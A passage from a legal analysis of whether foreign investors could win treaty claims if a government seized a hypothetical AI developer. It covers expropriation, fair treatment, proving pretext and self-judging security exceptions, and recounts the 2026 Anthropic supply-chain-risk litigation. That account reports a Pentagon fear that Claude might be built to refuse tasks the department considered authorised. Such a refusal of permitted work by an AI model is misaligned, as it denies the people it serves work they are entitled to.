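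A government that had taken control of an AI developer could make a serious argument under this rule. Safety is on the annex's list, which is not exhaustive according to a footnote. AI developers have published the capability thresholds beyond which they consider their own models dangerous. Porcaro imagines a company that has produced a bioweapon in its own laboratory, and few arbitrators would want to rule that a government could not intervene in that case. The government could also argue that taking only the control shares was the mildest effective response, since the business kept running and ordinary shareholders kept their dividends. In *Chemtura v. Canada* (2010), the tribunal accepted that Canada had acted against the pesticide lindane because of growing awareness of its dangers, and treated this as a valid use of police powers.

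But Canada did not take over the lindane business. The rule protects regulation, and acquiring one company's control shares doesn't look much like regulation. The measure would also look discriminatory if two rival developers had crossed the same threshold and kept their owners. The annex's exception also applies only to indirect expropriation, so a government that takes title has to pay, however good its reasons. Costa Rica took an American-owned estate to enlarge a national park, and in *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000) the tribunal held that the country owed full compensation despite its laudable environmental purpose.

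A government's motive has a limited role under these rules. A genuine safety motive can excuse a measure that would otherwise be an indirect expropriation. An improper motive counts against the government when a tribunal weighs the character of the measure, but it probably can't turn a modest loss into an expropriation. The tribunal in *Fireman's Fund v. Mexico* (2006) said that a measure's effects, rather than the government's intent, determine whether it is an expropriation.

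### Buyouts, administrators and orders about models

A compulsory buyout of every shareholder is direct expropriation, and the only serious dispute would be over the price. If the government wanted only 51% of Lab A, it could avoid directly expropriating foreign property by taking the entire stake from American shareholders, even if the company had only one class of shares.

An emergency order over a company's decisions is closer to *Biwater* if officials use it. Some orders only give a government the power to block decisions. Wolters Kluwer argues that an owner can lose effective control of a company even while its factories run as usual, but doubts that the Dutch order amounted to expropriation, because the minister had not yet blocked anything. Duration also matters. In *Wena Hotels v. Egypt* (2000), a state-owned company seized two hotels and held them for nearly a year, which was long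 enough to count as expropriation. Three weeks under an administrator would probably be too short.

An expropriation claim over an order to stop offering a model would be difficult to win. Lightfoot and colleagues think that a sweeping ban on a technology platform could amount to expropriation, but under the Korean agreement, market access and expected gains are not investments by themselves. Such an order also looks much more like ordinary safety regulation than a takeover does. The eighteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 was surely too short to count as expropriation. In *S.D. Myers v. Canada* (2000), Canada had closed its border to an American company's waste business for more than a year, and the tribunal found even that too temporary.

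Porcaro points out that a shutdown gives the remaining shareholders a better case, but a shutdown is also easier to defend as a safety measure, since the government would not be using the supposedly dangerous technology itself.

Both agreements also forbid a government from requiring an investor's business to transfer "a particular technology" or other proprietary knowledge to a person in its territory. This could cover an order to give a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, to a favoured competitor. It applies less clearly to an order to give them to the government itself. The government could also call the transaction procurement, which the ban does not cover. The tribunal in *Pope & Talbot* read a similar list of forbidden requirements strictly, so an investor could not count on a broad reading.

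The government might instead describe the order as a compulsory licence, which the expropriation article exempts if it complies with the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property. This defence seems weak, because those rules deal with compulsory licences mainly for patents, and developers protect their weights as trade secrets.

### The hard case of the control shares

In a control-share seizure, the government would directly take property from the American holders of Anthropic's two control shares, who have no treaty claim against the United States. SK Telecom and GIC could bring a treaty claim, but they would still have the same shares, votes and right to profits.

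The government would first ask which property right the shareholders had lost. Biloune had run his own project, and Biwater Gauff owned most of City Water, but a holder of 0.3% of Anthropic would never have controlled the company and could still sell its shares on Nasdaq. A 10% fall in the share price is also far less than the loss of almost all value that tribunals usually require.

The investors could answer that the list in *Sempra* concerns what the state does to the company, so officials who appoint the board and manage the business have displaced its management even if the claimant never ran it. The investors could also argue that they now own a different kind of asset. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds more than 240 million ordinary shares, according to Financial Express, so the people who control the company lose money when other shareholders do. A government that held only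 the two special shares could make the company supply government agencies at cost, give its technology away or stop funding new models, and the other shareholders would bear all the losses.

This helps the investors' argument about their expectations, because they accepted the risk of control by the founders and trustees, not by officials with no stake in the company. They could call the result a special sacrifice, because the government would have gained control of a trillion-dollar company partly at their expense.

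On balance, the government has the better argument on the day of the seizure. The investors have shown that their shares have become riskier, but not that the government has substantially deprived them of the shares. Their case would improve if the government later used its control against them. The annex covers "a series of actions", so a tribunal could consider the seizure together with later decisions to cancel commercial contracts or give away the company's models. If those decisions reduced the chipmaker's holding from $10 billion to $1 billion, it would have a strong claim, but it might have to lose most of its investment first.

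### Fair and equitable treatment

Investors who can't show an expropriation usually fall back on fair and equitable treatment, which doesn't require substantial deprivation. A small loss is sufficient if the state caused it by treating the investor badly enough. Lightfoot and colleagues list arbitrary conduct, denial of due process and frustration of an investor's legitimate expectations among the common grounds.

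Pope & Talbot won on this basis after losing on expropriation. The tribunal found that Canadian officials had breached the standard by subjecting the company to a hostile audit and threatening to cut its export quota after it filed its claim. The company had claimed $507.5 million, according to UNCTAD's *Pope & Talbot v. Canada*, but received only $527,000, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*.

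The American version of the standard is narrower than most. *Chapter Eleven Investment* requires fair and equitable treatment only as part of the minimum standard in customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow from a sense of legal obligation. It requires nothing "in addition to or beyond" that minimum, and *Chapter 15* has the same limit. The US government has long argued that disappointing an investor's expectations does not by itself breach the minimum standard. In *Glamis Gold v. United States* (2009), a Canadian mining company lost its claim over Californian mining rules after the tribunal held that only egregious and shocking conduct would breach it. Not every tribunal has been so strict, but an intervention at an AI developer that was merely clumsy or excessive would probably not breach the standard.

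Even under broader treaties, breaking domestic law isn't automatically unfair treatment. Wolters Kluwer cites *Gavrilović v. Croatia* (2018), in which the tribunal required something like a blatant disregard of the law or "a complete lack of candour or good faith". A pretextual seizure, in which a government invents a safety emergency to punish a company's leaders, would fit that description well.

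Mason's award against South Korea is the best precedent for Lab A's foreign shareholders, because the American hedge fund won even under the narrower minimum standard in the US–Korea agreement. Korean officials had improperly pressed the national pension fund to vote for the Samsung merger. Elliott, another American hedge fund, won an award over the same events, and South Korea challenged that award in the English courts. A Korean shareholder in Lab A could argue that taking over shareholders' votes is worse than pressing one shareholder to vote a certain way.

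Jaan Tallinn may have broader treaty protection than the Korean or Singaporean investors. The treaty between the United States and Estonia dates from the 1990s, when American treaties generally promised fair and equitable treatment without tying it to the minimum standard in customary international law, and separately banned arbitrary measures.

If their expropriation claims failed, the Singaporean fund and the Korean chipmaker could still claim unfair treatment and seek the $3 billion they would lose in a 10% fall. They would have to prove that the unfair treatment caused the loss. The government would answer that at least part of the fall came from the news that Lab A's model was dangerous, and would have happened no matter who controlled the company.

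## Showing that the stated reason is a pretext

A claim of unfair treatment over Lab A would depend largely on why the government acted. The Singaporean fund and the Korean chipmaker would have a good case if officials invented the danger, but they would have to prove that, and the government would hold most of the evidence.

### What the investors must prove

In arbitration, whoever alleges a fact normally has to prove it, so the investor has to prove that the state's reason is a pretext. Arbitrators usually ask whether a fact is more likely than not, but some want stronger evidence before they find that a state acted in bad faith. The tribunal in *Bayindir v. Pakistan* (2009) called the standard for proving bad faith demanding, especially when the evidence is circumstantial. Bayindir, a Turkish construction company, claimed that Pakistan had expelled it from a motorway project to save money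 and favour local firms. It lost because it had fallen behind schedule and the tribunal thought Pakistan had genuine reasons to act under the contract.

In practice, the investor does not carry the whole burden of proof. If the investor produces good evidence that the official reason is false and the government offers nothing in reply, the government will probably lose on that point. A government that relies on a defence such as necessity must also prove the facts behind it.

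### How arbitrators infer a motive

Officials seldom write down an improper motive, so arbitrators mostly infer one from what the state did. *ADC v. Hungary* (2006) concerned two Cypriot companies that had helped build and run terminals at Budapest airport. In December 2001 the transport minister issued a decree that ended their role and gave the business to a state body. Hungary argued that the takeover served its strategic interests and that it had to align its law with the European Union's before joining.

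The tribunal asked which EU rule had required this, and Hungary could not give a convincing answer. The tribunal held that a treaty requires "some genuine interest of the public", and that a state can't create one just by mentioning it. Hungary had also sold most of the airport business to a British company in 2005, which made its appeal to strategic interests harder to believe. The investors won about $76 million.

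The most detailed findings on motive come from the three Yukos awards of 2014. Yukos was Russia's largest oil company, and its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, had financed opposition parties. After police arrested him in October 2003, the tax authorities billed Yukos more than $24 billion for the years 2000 to 2004. Russia presented the bills as ordinary tax enforcement against a company that had routed its sales through shell companies in low-tax regions.

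The tribunal found that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets. The tax authorities had treated the shell companies' sales as Yukos's own, but then refused Yukos the value-added tax exemption for exports because the paperwork was in the shell companies' names. They also ignored repeated offers to settle, which a government that mainly wanted to collect the tax would at least have considered.

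In December 2004 the state auctioned Yukos's main production subsidiary. An unknown company formed about two weeks earlier bought it for $9.4 billion, well below the valuation by the bank the government had hired. Within days the state oil company Rosneft had bought that company. The arbitrators accepted that these transactions served Rosneft's interests but doubted that they served the Russian public's.

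Yukos had abused some of its tax arrangements. The tribunal reduced the damages by 25% for this but did not treat it as an excuse for what Russia had done. *Investment treaty arbitration*, from the shareholders' law firm A&O Shearman, puts the award at more than $50 billion, though collecting it has been difficult.

In *Quasar de Valores v. Russia* (2012), a few Spanish funds with tiny holdings in Yukos persuaded a different tribunal that the tax bills were a pretext for seizing the company's assets, and won about $2 million. A Swedish court later ruled that the tribunal had lacked jurisdiction, on grounds unrelated to the evidence of motive.

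Unequal treatment is another common sign of pretext. The main Yukos tribunal thought Russia might well have discriminated against the company, since other oil companies had used the same low-tax regions, but it did not need to decide the point. American investors in the online retailer Coupang are now also alleging unequal treatment, in a claim against South Korea under the US–Korea agreement. They say Korea treated Coupang's subsidiary more harshly after a data breach than it treated comparable Korean and Chinese companies, according to *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, by the law firm White & Case.

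Some of these signs would be less useful against a government that seized an AI developer. Rosneft's ending up with the oil fields mattered in the Yukos case because a state doesn't need an oil field to collect a tax. But a government that honestly feared a model would want control of it. The investors would learn more from what the government did next. If officials gave the model to a political ally's company, or dropped the safety measures they had said were urgent, the seizure would look much more like Yukos.

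### The human-rights route

Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights deals with pretexts directly. It forbids a state to restrict a person's rights for any purpose other than those the convention allows. A claimant must combine it with another convention right, such as the right to liberty.

In *Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 18 for the first time. Vladimir Gusinsky owned Media-Most, whose television channel NTV had criticised the Kremlin. In June 2000 prosecutors had him held for three days on suspicion of fraud. While he was in jail, the acting press minister offered to have the charges dropped if he sold Media-Most to the state-controlled gas company Gazprom. Gusinsky signed the sale in July. The minister signed an annex to the contract promising to end the prosecution, and an investigator then closed the case.

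The court held that a state may not use detention as part of a commercial bargain. Gusinsky had a minister's signature on the deal, and few claimants will have proof that good. Even so, the court awarded him only his legal costs, and he did not get his company back.

For years the court demanded something close to this level of proof. In 2011, ruling on Yukos's own complaint, it found that Russia had violated the company's rights to a fair hearing and to property, but not that Russia had misused the tax proceedings to destroy the company. Three years later the arbitrators found that it had. The court relaxed its approach in *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), where it accepted circumstantial evidence and asked which purpose was predominant.

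Citizens and local companies can use this route against their own government, which they can't do under an investment treaty. If the French government seized Mistral, or the British government seized Google DeepMind, the company could apply after exhausting its options in the national courts. Its shareholders would have more difficulty. In *Albert v. Hungary* (2020), the court refused to hear shareholders' complaints about measures aimed at their banks, because the banks themselves should have applied. The court makes exceptions where a company can't realistically apply, and these might cover a developer whose new directors all owed their jobs to the government.

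The European Convention on Human Rights binds only the 46 members of the Council of Europe, so nobody can use it to challenge a seizure by the United States. The American Convention on Human Rights has a similar ban on misusing restrictions on rights, but the United States signed it and never ratified it.

### Evidence the government can withhold

The US agreements with South Korea and Singapore both let a government withhold any information if it "determines" that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. This could be a serious problem for investors in an AI developer. For example, officials might say that Lab A's model can help a novice make a biological weapon. They might have tested it in a classified laboratory, and they would have good reason not to publish the questions or the answers.

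The investors would want Lab A's test results, but after the takeover the government would control Lab A's files and employ its staff. Former employees could testify, though some might fear prosecution for revealing secrets. The best remaining evidence would probably come from outside evaluators who had tested the model before the seizure, or from reports Lab A had already published.

Arbitrators can sometimes draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that a missing document would have hurt the party that withheld it. Many tribunals follow the International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which allow this when a party does not produce a requested document and has no satisfactory explanation. The investor should first ask for a specific document that the state probably has, and offer some evidence of its own that supports the same conclusion. Under these rules the arbitrators, not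 the state, decide whether a claim of secrecy is compelling.

Under the two American agreements, the state makes the decision. A tribunal could hardly call an explanation unsatisfactory if the treaty permits it, at least while the state appears to be acting in good faith. But the arbitrators don't have to assume that the secret test supports the government either. If the government needs to prove a danger and produces only a one-page summary, they can find that it hasn't proved the danger.

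*Corfu Channel* (1949) supports this middle position. Britain refused to produce naval orders, citing secrecy, and the ICJ drew no conclusion against it from the refusal. But the court also let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because Albania had exclusive control of the waters where mines had struck two British warships. Lab A's investors could argue that they need the same latitude, since the government controls both the company and the tests.

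### The record in the Anthropic cases

The litigation over Anthropic indicates what evidence might be available. Anthropic argued that officials had cited national security to punish the company, and Lab A's investors would have to make the same kind of argument, although neither Anthropic case concerned a seizure or a treaty.

In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin accepted this argument about one of the two supply-chain designations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act and treat its services as *essential* to national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th, and the measures followed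 the next day. A four-page memo explaining the risk came one business day after Hegseth announced the designation.

The department had also skipped required steps. Its rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the memo came from Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating the contract. The law required the department to tell Congress which milder measures it had considered, but it did not.

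Officials' words and actions were even more damaging. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memo cited the company's hostility in the press as a reason the risk had grown. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. His account of the danger also changed. On 17 March he warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates.

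The government says the dispute was about control of military technology, not speech. It told Lin that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly, and that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish the company for its statements. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

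Lin first asked whether Anthropic's speech had been a substantial motive for the government's actions. Once Anthropic had shown that it was, the government had to prove that it would have done the same anyway, not just that it could have. She held that the government had not proved this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, the company had received a top-secret facility clearance in that time, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded its powers under the statute. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

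A month later the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a different statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions in her case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory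 supply updates.

In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two courts also treated missing procedure differently. Lin saw the skipped steps as a sign that the department had decided first and found its reasons later. The appeals court's majority held that the shortcomings in its case were harmless because a proper process would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. But no process will change the mind of an official who has already decided, so on this reasoning skipping the process could matter least in the strongest cases of pretext.

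Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

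Investors challenging a future seizure probably won't have this much evidence of pretext. The government put its whole administrative record on the public docket and did not claim any of it was too sensitive to share. Its officials had also announced the punishment on social media before they completed the paperwork. A better-advised government would commission the risk assessment first, from the right office, and would not express its opinion of the company's leaders.

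### When the danger is also real

The most likely case for an AI developer is probably mixed motives, where a model really is dangerous and officials also have a grudge against its developers. Developers expect their models to cross the danger thresholds they have published, so a government that wanted to take over a company for political reasons could wait for the company to announce an emergency rather than invent one. Security officials might then recommend action in good faith to a president who wanted it for other reasons.

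Investment law has no settled test for seizures with mixed motives. Suppose the Singaporean fund and the Korean chipmaker can prove their full $3 billion loss from a 10% fall in Lab A's share price, and the tribunal thinks security accounted for 60% of the decision to seize the company. If the tribunal asks which purpose was predominant, as the European Court of Human Rights did in *Merabishvili*, the investors may get nothing. If it divides responsibility, they might get 40% of their loss, or $1.2 billion. White & Case report that the tribunal in *Devas v. India* did something similar when it attributed 60% of a cancelled satellite deal to security and reduced the damages. Another tribunal rejected India's security defence over the same deal.

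Lin's test would help the investors most, because the government would have to prove that it would have seized Lab A even without the quarrel. The investors could point to any rival that had crossed the same threshold and that the government had not seized, but Lab A's newest model may be the first to cross it.

The investors would do better to ask why the danger required this measure. A model's ability to help make weapons is a good reason to restrict access to it or to install inspectors at the company. It is a weaker reason to take permanent control of the company's board, and weaker still if the government never considered anything milder. The investors can make this argument without seeing the classified tests, because it works even if the tests are genuine.

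## What the national-security exceptions say

Lab A's investors could argue that a dangerous model is no reason to take over the company's board. The treaty's security exception determines whether arbitrators may consider that argument. Some treaties let arbitrators decide whether a takeover was necessary, but the US–Korea agreement requires them to accept the government's claim that it was.

### Four kinds of clause

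| Type | Example | Operative words | Who decides what was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | China–Netherlands BIT (2001) | None | The tribunal, if the state pleads necessity |
| "Necessary" | US–Japan FCN treaty (1953) and most US BITs | "necessary to protect its essential security interests" | The court or tribunal, though the United States disagrees |
| Self-judging | US–Singapore FTA (2003) | measures "that it considers necessary" to protect those interests | The government, perhaps if it acts in good faith |
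| Non-reviewable | US–Korea FTA (2007) | the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies" | The government |

*Legal Opinion on General Exceptions and Security Exceptions in Investment Agreements* (Nadakavukaren and Polanco Lazo, 2023), written for the Swiss government, reports that most investment treaties in force have no security exception. The Netherlands rarely includes one in its treaties, and its treaty with China appears to have none. The lack of an exception would help Nexperia's Chinese owner in a claim over the Dutch order. Without a security exception, a government can plead necessity, but it generally has to show that its measure was the only way to avert the peril, which would be hard if milder measures were available.

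Under a clause that allows "necessary" measures, the government doesn't have to meet all the conditions of the necessity plea. But a court or tribunal can still judge whether the measure was necessary, as the ICJ held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). According to James Mendenhall, a former US negotiator of investment agreements, in his chapter of *Sovereign Investment* (Sauvant, Sachs and Schmit Jongbloed, 2012), nearly all American BITs from before 1998 lack the words "it considers". The Estonian treaty that would cover Jaan Tallinn dates from 1994, so it probably lacks them too.

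Adding "it considers" to a security exception changes the question from what was necessary to what the government believed was necessary. An investor can no longer win just by showing that a milder measure would have worked. The investor may still argue that the government never believed its stated reason, in which case evidence of pretext becomes decisive.

The Korean agreement has the same main text as the Singapore one, but a footnote in its *Exceptions* chapter requires a tribunal to find that the clause applies once a government invokes it in an arbitration. This would apparently be so even if an official had admitted in writing that he invented the emergency.

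### How the American wording developed

In 1946 the United States accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the ICJ, but not over matters essentially within its domestic jurisdiction "as determined by the United States of America". This exception became known as the Connally Reservation, after the senator who proposed the quoted phrase. It soon caused problems for the United States, because a state sued at the court could invoke any limit that its opponent had placed on its own acceptance of jurisdiction.

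Bulgaria invoked the reservation after it shot down a civilian airliner in July 1955 and the United States sued. American lawyers first objected that Bulgaria was using the reservation in bad faith. They then withdrew the objection, because their own government had always maintained that a determination under the reservation was "an absolute bar to jurisdiction", however arbitrary. The United States dropped the case. In 1985 Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that the country had tried seven times to bring another state before the court and had never succeeded. He partly blamed the reservation.

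American negotiators seldom stated plainly in investment treaties that the security exceptions were self-judging. The main departure was a 1992 treaty with Russia, which never entered into force. In a protocol to that treaty, both governments agreed that its security clause was self-judging. The State Department told the Senate in the 1990s that the security exceptions in US bilateral investment treaties were self-judging, although each side "would expect the provisions to be applied by the other in good faith". Such statements are weak evidence of what a treaty means because they give only one side's view.

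Mendenhall can only guess why the other treaties were vaguer. Perhaps the partners refused clearer wording, or the Americans feared that it would invite abuse. The Americans may also have worried that clearer wording in a new treaty would imply that older treaties meant something different. One tribunal later drew that conclusion when it compared Argentina's treaty with Russia's.

The NAFTA drafts, which the three governments later released, show little agreement. The United States proposed its usual "necessary" clause with a note that read "This provision is self-judging." Mexico first wanted a single sentence that would let a government deny the investment chapter's benefits for reasons of national security, but by May 1992 it had accepted the American text. Canada proposed a detailed list of permitted grounds, along with rules on notice and consultation.

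By August the negotiators had replaced all this with a list modelled on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that is now part of the World Trade Organization's rules. They added "it considers" and dropped the American note. The Americans then tried to keep arbitrators away from decisions to block foreign acquisitions on security grounds. An early draft presented this as clarifying what the exception already meant. The final version excluded those decisions from arbitration but used the phrase "without prejudice" to leave open whether arbitrators could review other uses of the exception.

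The three governments left open the general question of whether the exception was self-judging, but the US administration told Congress that it was. Mendenhall finds no sign that Canada ever agreed.

The United States put "it considers" into its BITs with Mozambique in 1998 and Bahrain in 1999. The Bush administration made the phrase standard in the trade agreements it negotiated after the September 2001 attacks, beginning with Singapore and Chile. Other countries, such as India and Malaysia, have also used the phrase. It appears in the chapter on *General and Security Exceptions* in their trade agreement with each other.

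The footnote came out of a dispute about ports. In 2006 Dubai Ports World, owned by the government of Dubai, bought P&O, a British firm that provided services at several American ports. The US committee that screens foreign investment had not blocked the purchase, but after an outcry in Congress, Dubai Ports World sold the American business. Later that year Congress considered a trade agreement with Oman that gave Omani companies access to the same kind of work, and some members feared that the government would be unable to keep out a similar buyer.

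Mendenhall was among the officials from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) who assured them that it could, because the exception was self-judging. The members answered that nothing in the agreement kept a dispute panel from reviewing use of the exception. They also pointed out that if the exception was self-judging, other countries could abuse it against American exports. These two complaints called for opposite changes, and the footnote dealt only with the first. USTR agreed to add the footnote as part of a wider trade deal with Democrats in Congress.

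That deal must date from 10 May 2007, not 2008 as Mendenhall writes, because his own notes date the law approving the Peru agreement, which contains the footnote, to 2007. The United States and South Korea signed their agreement on 30 June 2007, a few weeks after the deal. Members of Congress had wanted to keep foreign buyers out of American ports, but the footnote covers any measure for which a government invokes the exception, including the seizure of an American company with Korean shareholders.

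### Who should judge a claim of national security?

The United States holds that all of its security exceptions are self-judging, with or without the words "it considers", and that a tribunal cannot review even an invocation in bad faith. It reasons partly that courts and trade bodies are badly placed to judge threats to a country's survival. Sofaer thought that letting the ICJ rule on self-defence would surrender to the court the power to judge American efforts to protect the nation. At a GATT meeting in 1982, the American representative said that the organisation had no role in a military crisis and no power to question a member's judgment of its own security.

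If a clause covers whatever a government "considers" necessary, the government's own statement may be the best evidence of what it considers necessary. The government could often lawfully withhold the documents a tribunal would need to look further. Mendenhall therefore thinks that a review for good faith might differ little in practice from no review.

Other governments have taken similar positions when defending their own measures. In 1982 the European Economic Community restricted imports from Argentina and said that each country was the final judge of its own security measures. The United States made much the same argument in 1996, when the European Communities challenged its sanctions on Cuba. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued guidelines on investment screening in 2009 that also treat essential security concerns as self-judging.

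One objection to this textual argument is that it would leave no remedy under the treaty against a government acting in bad faith. The legal scholars Dapo Akande and Sope Williams argue from the same wording that a government that does not believe a measure is necessary does not "consider" it necessary, so the exception doesn't cover the measure. Mendenhall calls their reading plausible. He adds that all states must apply treaties in good faith, but that this duty doesn't settle who decides whether they have done so.

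The objection is especially strong for a pretextual seizure, because bad faith is the investor's whole complaint. On the American view, Lab A's investors could prove everything Anthropic proved before Judge Lin and still lose. The worry that arbitrators will second-guess difficult security decisions is also weaker here, because arbitrators can find that officials did not believe what they said without deciding how dangerous a model is.

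The US position is convincing for treaties with the footnote, because its wording leaves little room to argue otherwise. The position is reasonable but open to dispute for treaties that say "it considers", and weak for those that say only "necessary". Mendenhall suggests that doubt about the rules, which the footnote removes, may itself have restrained governments, because they could never be sure that a tribunal would accept an abusive claim.

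### Would a dangerous AI model fit?

A security exception can also limit the kinds of threat it covers. Article XXI of the GATT includes the words "it considers", but the measure must also relate to nuclear materials, or to traffic in arms and other military supplies, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". American investment treaties since 2001 have no such list and refer only to "essential security interests". The GATT covers trade in goods, so nobody could use it to challenge the takeover of a company. But according to Nadakavukaren and Polanco Lazo, the European Union's investment agreements closely follow a parallel clause from the trade rules on services, and Canada's rely heavily on that clause.

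Suppose the US government says that Lab A's newest model can help a novice make a biological weapon. That danger has nothing to do with nuclear materials. Even a model that could help design an atomic bomb is not a nuclear material, though a government might argue that controlling the model relates to such materials.

The exception for military supply fits some seizures better. The GATT clause covers only goods and materials, which doesn't easily describe software that customers use over the internet, but NAFTA's version also covers services and technology. That could include a model that Lab A supplied to the Pentagon. But the government would then be relying on the model's usefulness to the armed forces, after telling the public that the model was too dangerous to leave in private hands.

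The United States would probably have to argue that there was an emergency in international relations. This would be easy to show if a foreign government had just stolen the model or was using it to attack American power stations. A bad test result in a Californian laboratory is not obviously an emergency between states. Officials could cite the technological race with China, but it has lasted for years, which makes it hard to call an emergency.

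Mendenhall similarly doubts that NAFTA's list would clearly cover a more ordinary case, in which the United States blocks a Canadian company from buying an American telecoms firm. A government might reply that the words "it considers" let it decide for itself whether a situation is on the list. If a tribunal disagreed, the investor would have a real argument based on the list, even if the government had acted in good faith.

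The phrase "essential security interests" would cover the biological threat without much difficulty, and probably also a model that could carry out large cyberattacks. The State Department told the Senate in 1992 that, outside war or a national emergency, a measure should have a "clear and direct relationship" to essential security. A threshold for help with weapons would meet that test.

Developers also publish thresholds for other abilities, such as automating AI research, whose link to security depends on a prediction. Under the Singapore and Korean agreements, the government makes that prediction, and an investor would find it very hard to show that officials did not believe it. Mendenhall notes that a narrow list gives a tribunal something to test a government's good faith against, which the tribunal lacks when an exception combines "it considers" with an open-ended phrase.

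### Does anything limit review under the Singapore agreement?

A side letter with the same effect as the Korean footnote would make the Singapore agreement much less useful to investors, but no such letter seems to exist. *Chapter 15* makes four exchanges of letters part of the agreement, on customary international law, expropriation, land and a possible appeals body. The land letter, from the Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry (2003), concerns Singapore's land acquisition law. USTR's *Singapore Documents* lists several more letters, on matters such as telecoms and optical disks, but none has a title that mentions security.

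Governments can expressly exclude review when they want to. In 2005 Singapore itself exchanged letters with India that made security decisions under their trade agreement non-justiciable, meaning arbitrators cannot review them. *Chapter 15* also lets a government take some questions away from the arbitrators. If a government says that a reservation it listed in certain annexes covers its measure, it can have the tribunal refer that point to the two governments' joint committee, which has 60 days to give a binding answer. There is no such procedure for the security exception.

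The United States would reply that the later footnote begins with "For greater certainty", a phrase negotiators use to clarify a text without changing it. On this view, the footnote only spelled out what the shorter Singapore clause already meant. But Singapore never agreed to the footnote, and members of Congress demanded it because they doubted that the shorter clause was enough. The investors' argument seems stronger. With it, they could probably obtain a review of the government's good faith, but not a fresh decision about whether the seizure was necessary.

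### Lab A's remaining claimant

The Korean chipmaker's claim would fail once the United States invoked the exception. Because the exception applies to the whole agreement, the claim would fail even if the government had taken the chipmaker's $10 billion of shares outright and paid nothing. The chipmaker might argue that the exception permits the seizure but doesn't cancel the duty to pay for it. Nadakavukaren and Polanco Lazo found one decision in which an exception applied but the state still had to compensate the investor. That decision is controversial, depended on the wording of a different kind of clause, and conflicts with most awards on security exceptions.

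The chipmaker would probably do better in an American court, where its constitutional right to compensation doesn't depend on the treaty. If the chipmaker waived that claim to start an arbitration, and the government then invoked the footnote, the company could get no compensation at all.

Invoking the exception would have some downside for the US government, because South Korea could use the same footnote against American investors, including those now suing it over Coupang. But this would probably not deter a government willing to seize a trillion-dollar company.

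Among Anthropic's shareholders, the footnote would defeat treaty claims by SK Telecom, Samsung and SK hynix, but GIC, Temasek and probably Tallinn could still bring arguable claims. Japan's treaty has the "necessary" wording, which is much better for investors than the wording in Singapore's, but SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI, cannot use it without the Japanese government.

At Lab A, the stake held by investors with an arguable claim falls from 3% of the company to 2%. The Singaporean fund holds that entire 2%, which is worth $20 billion, and would lose $2 billion if the share price fell by 10%. To recover any of that loss, the fund would first have to persuade the arbitrators that they are allowed to examine whether the US government believed the reason it gave, and then prove that it did not.

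## How tribunals have reviewed claims of national security

Lab A's Singaporean fund needs arbitrators who will examine whether the US government believed its stated reason for the seizure. Past tribunals have mostly been willing to review claims of national security, and one did so even under a footnote like the one in the US–Korea agreement. They have been much less willing to find that a government was insincere, and no investment tribunal seems yet to have rejected a security exception for being invoked in bad faith.

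### Argentina's economic crisis

In the 1990s Argentina attracted American investors to its gas industry by letting companies calculate their tariffs in dollars. The economy collapsed at the end of 2001. Savers lost access to their deposits, dozens of people died in riots, and the country had five presidents in two weeks. In January 2002 the government converted the tariffs to pesos, the measure that Sempra challenged, and the peso soon lost about two-thirds of its value.

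The treaty between the United States and Argentina allows measures "necessary" for public order or essential security, without the words "it considers". Argentina still argued that the clause was self-judging, because the United States had later described its clauses that way. Bahmaei and Sabzevari (2022), in *Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche*, recount how successive tribunals rejected this argument because later American statements to other countries did not show what Argentina had agreed to in 1991. The tribunals accepted that an economic crisis could threaten essential security, but disagreed about whether Argentina's crisis had made its measures necessary.

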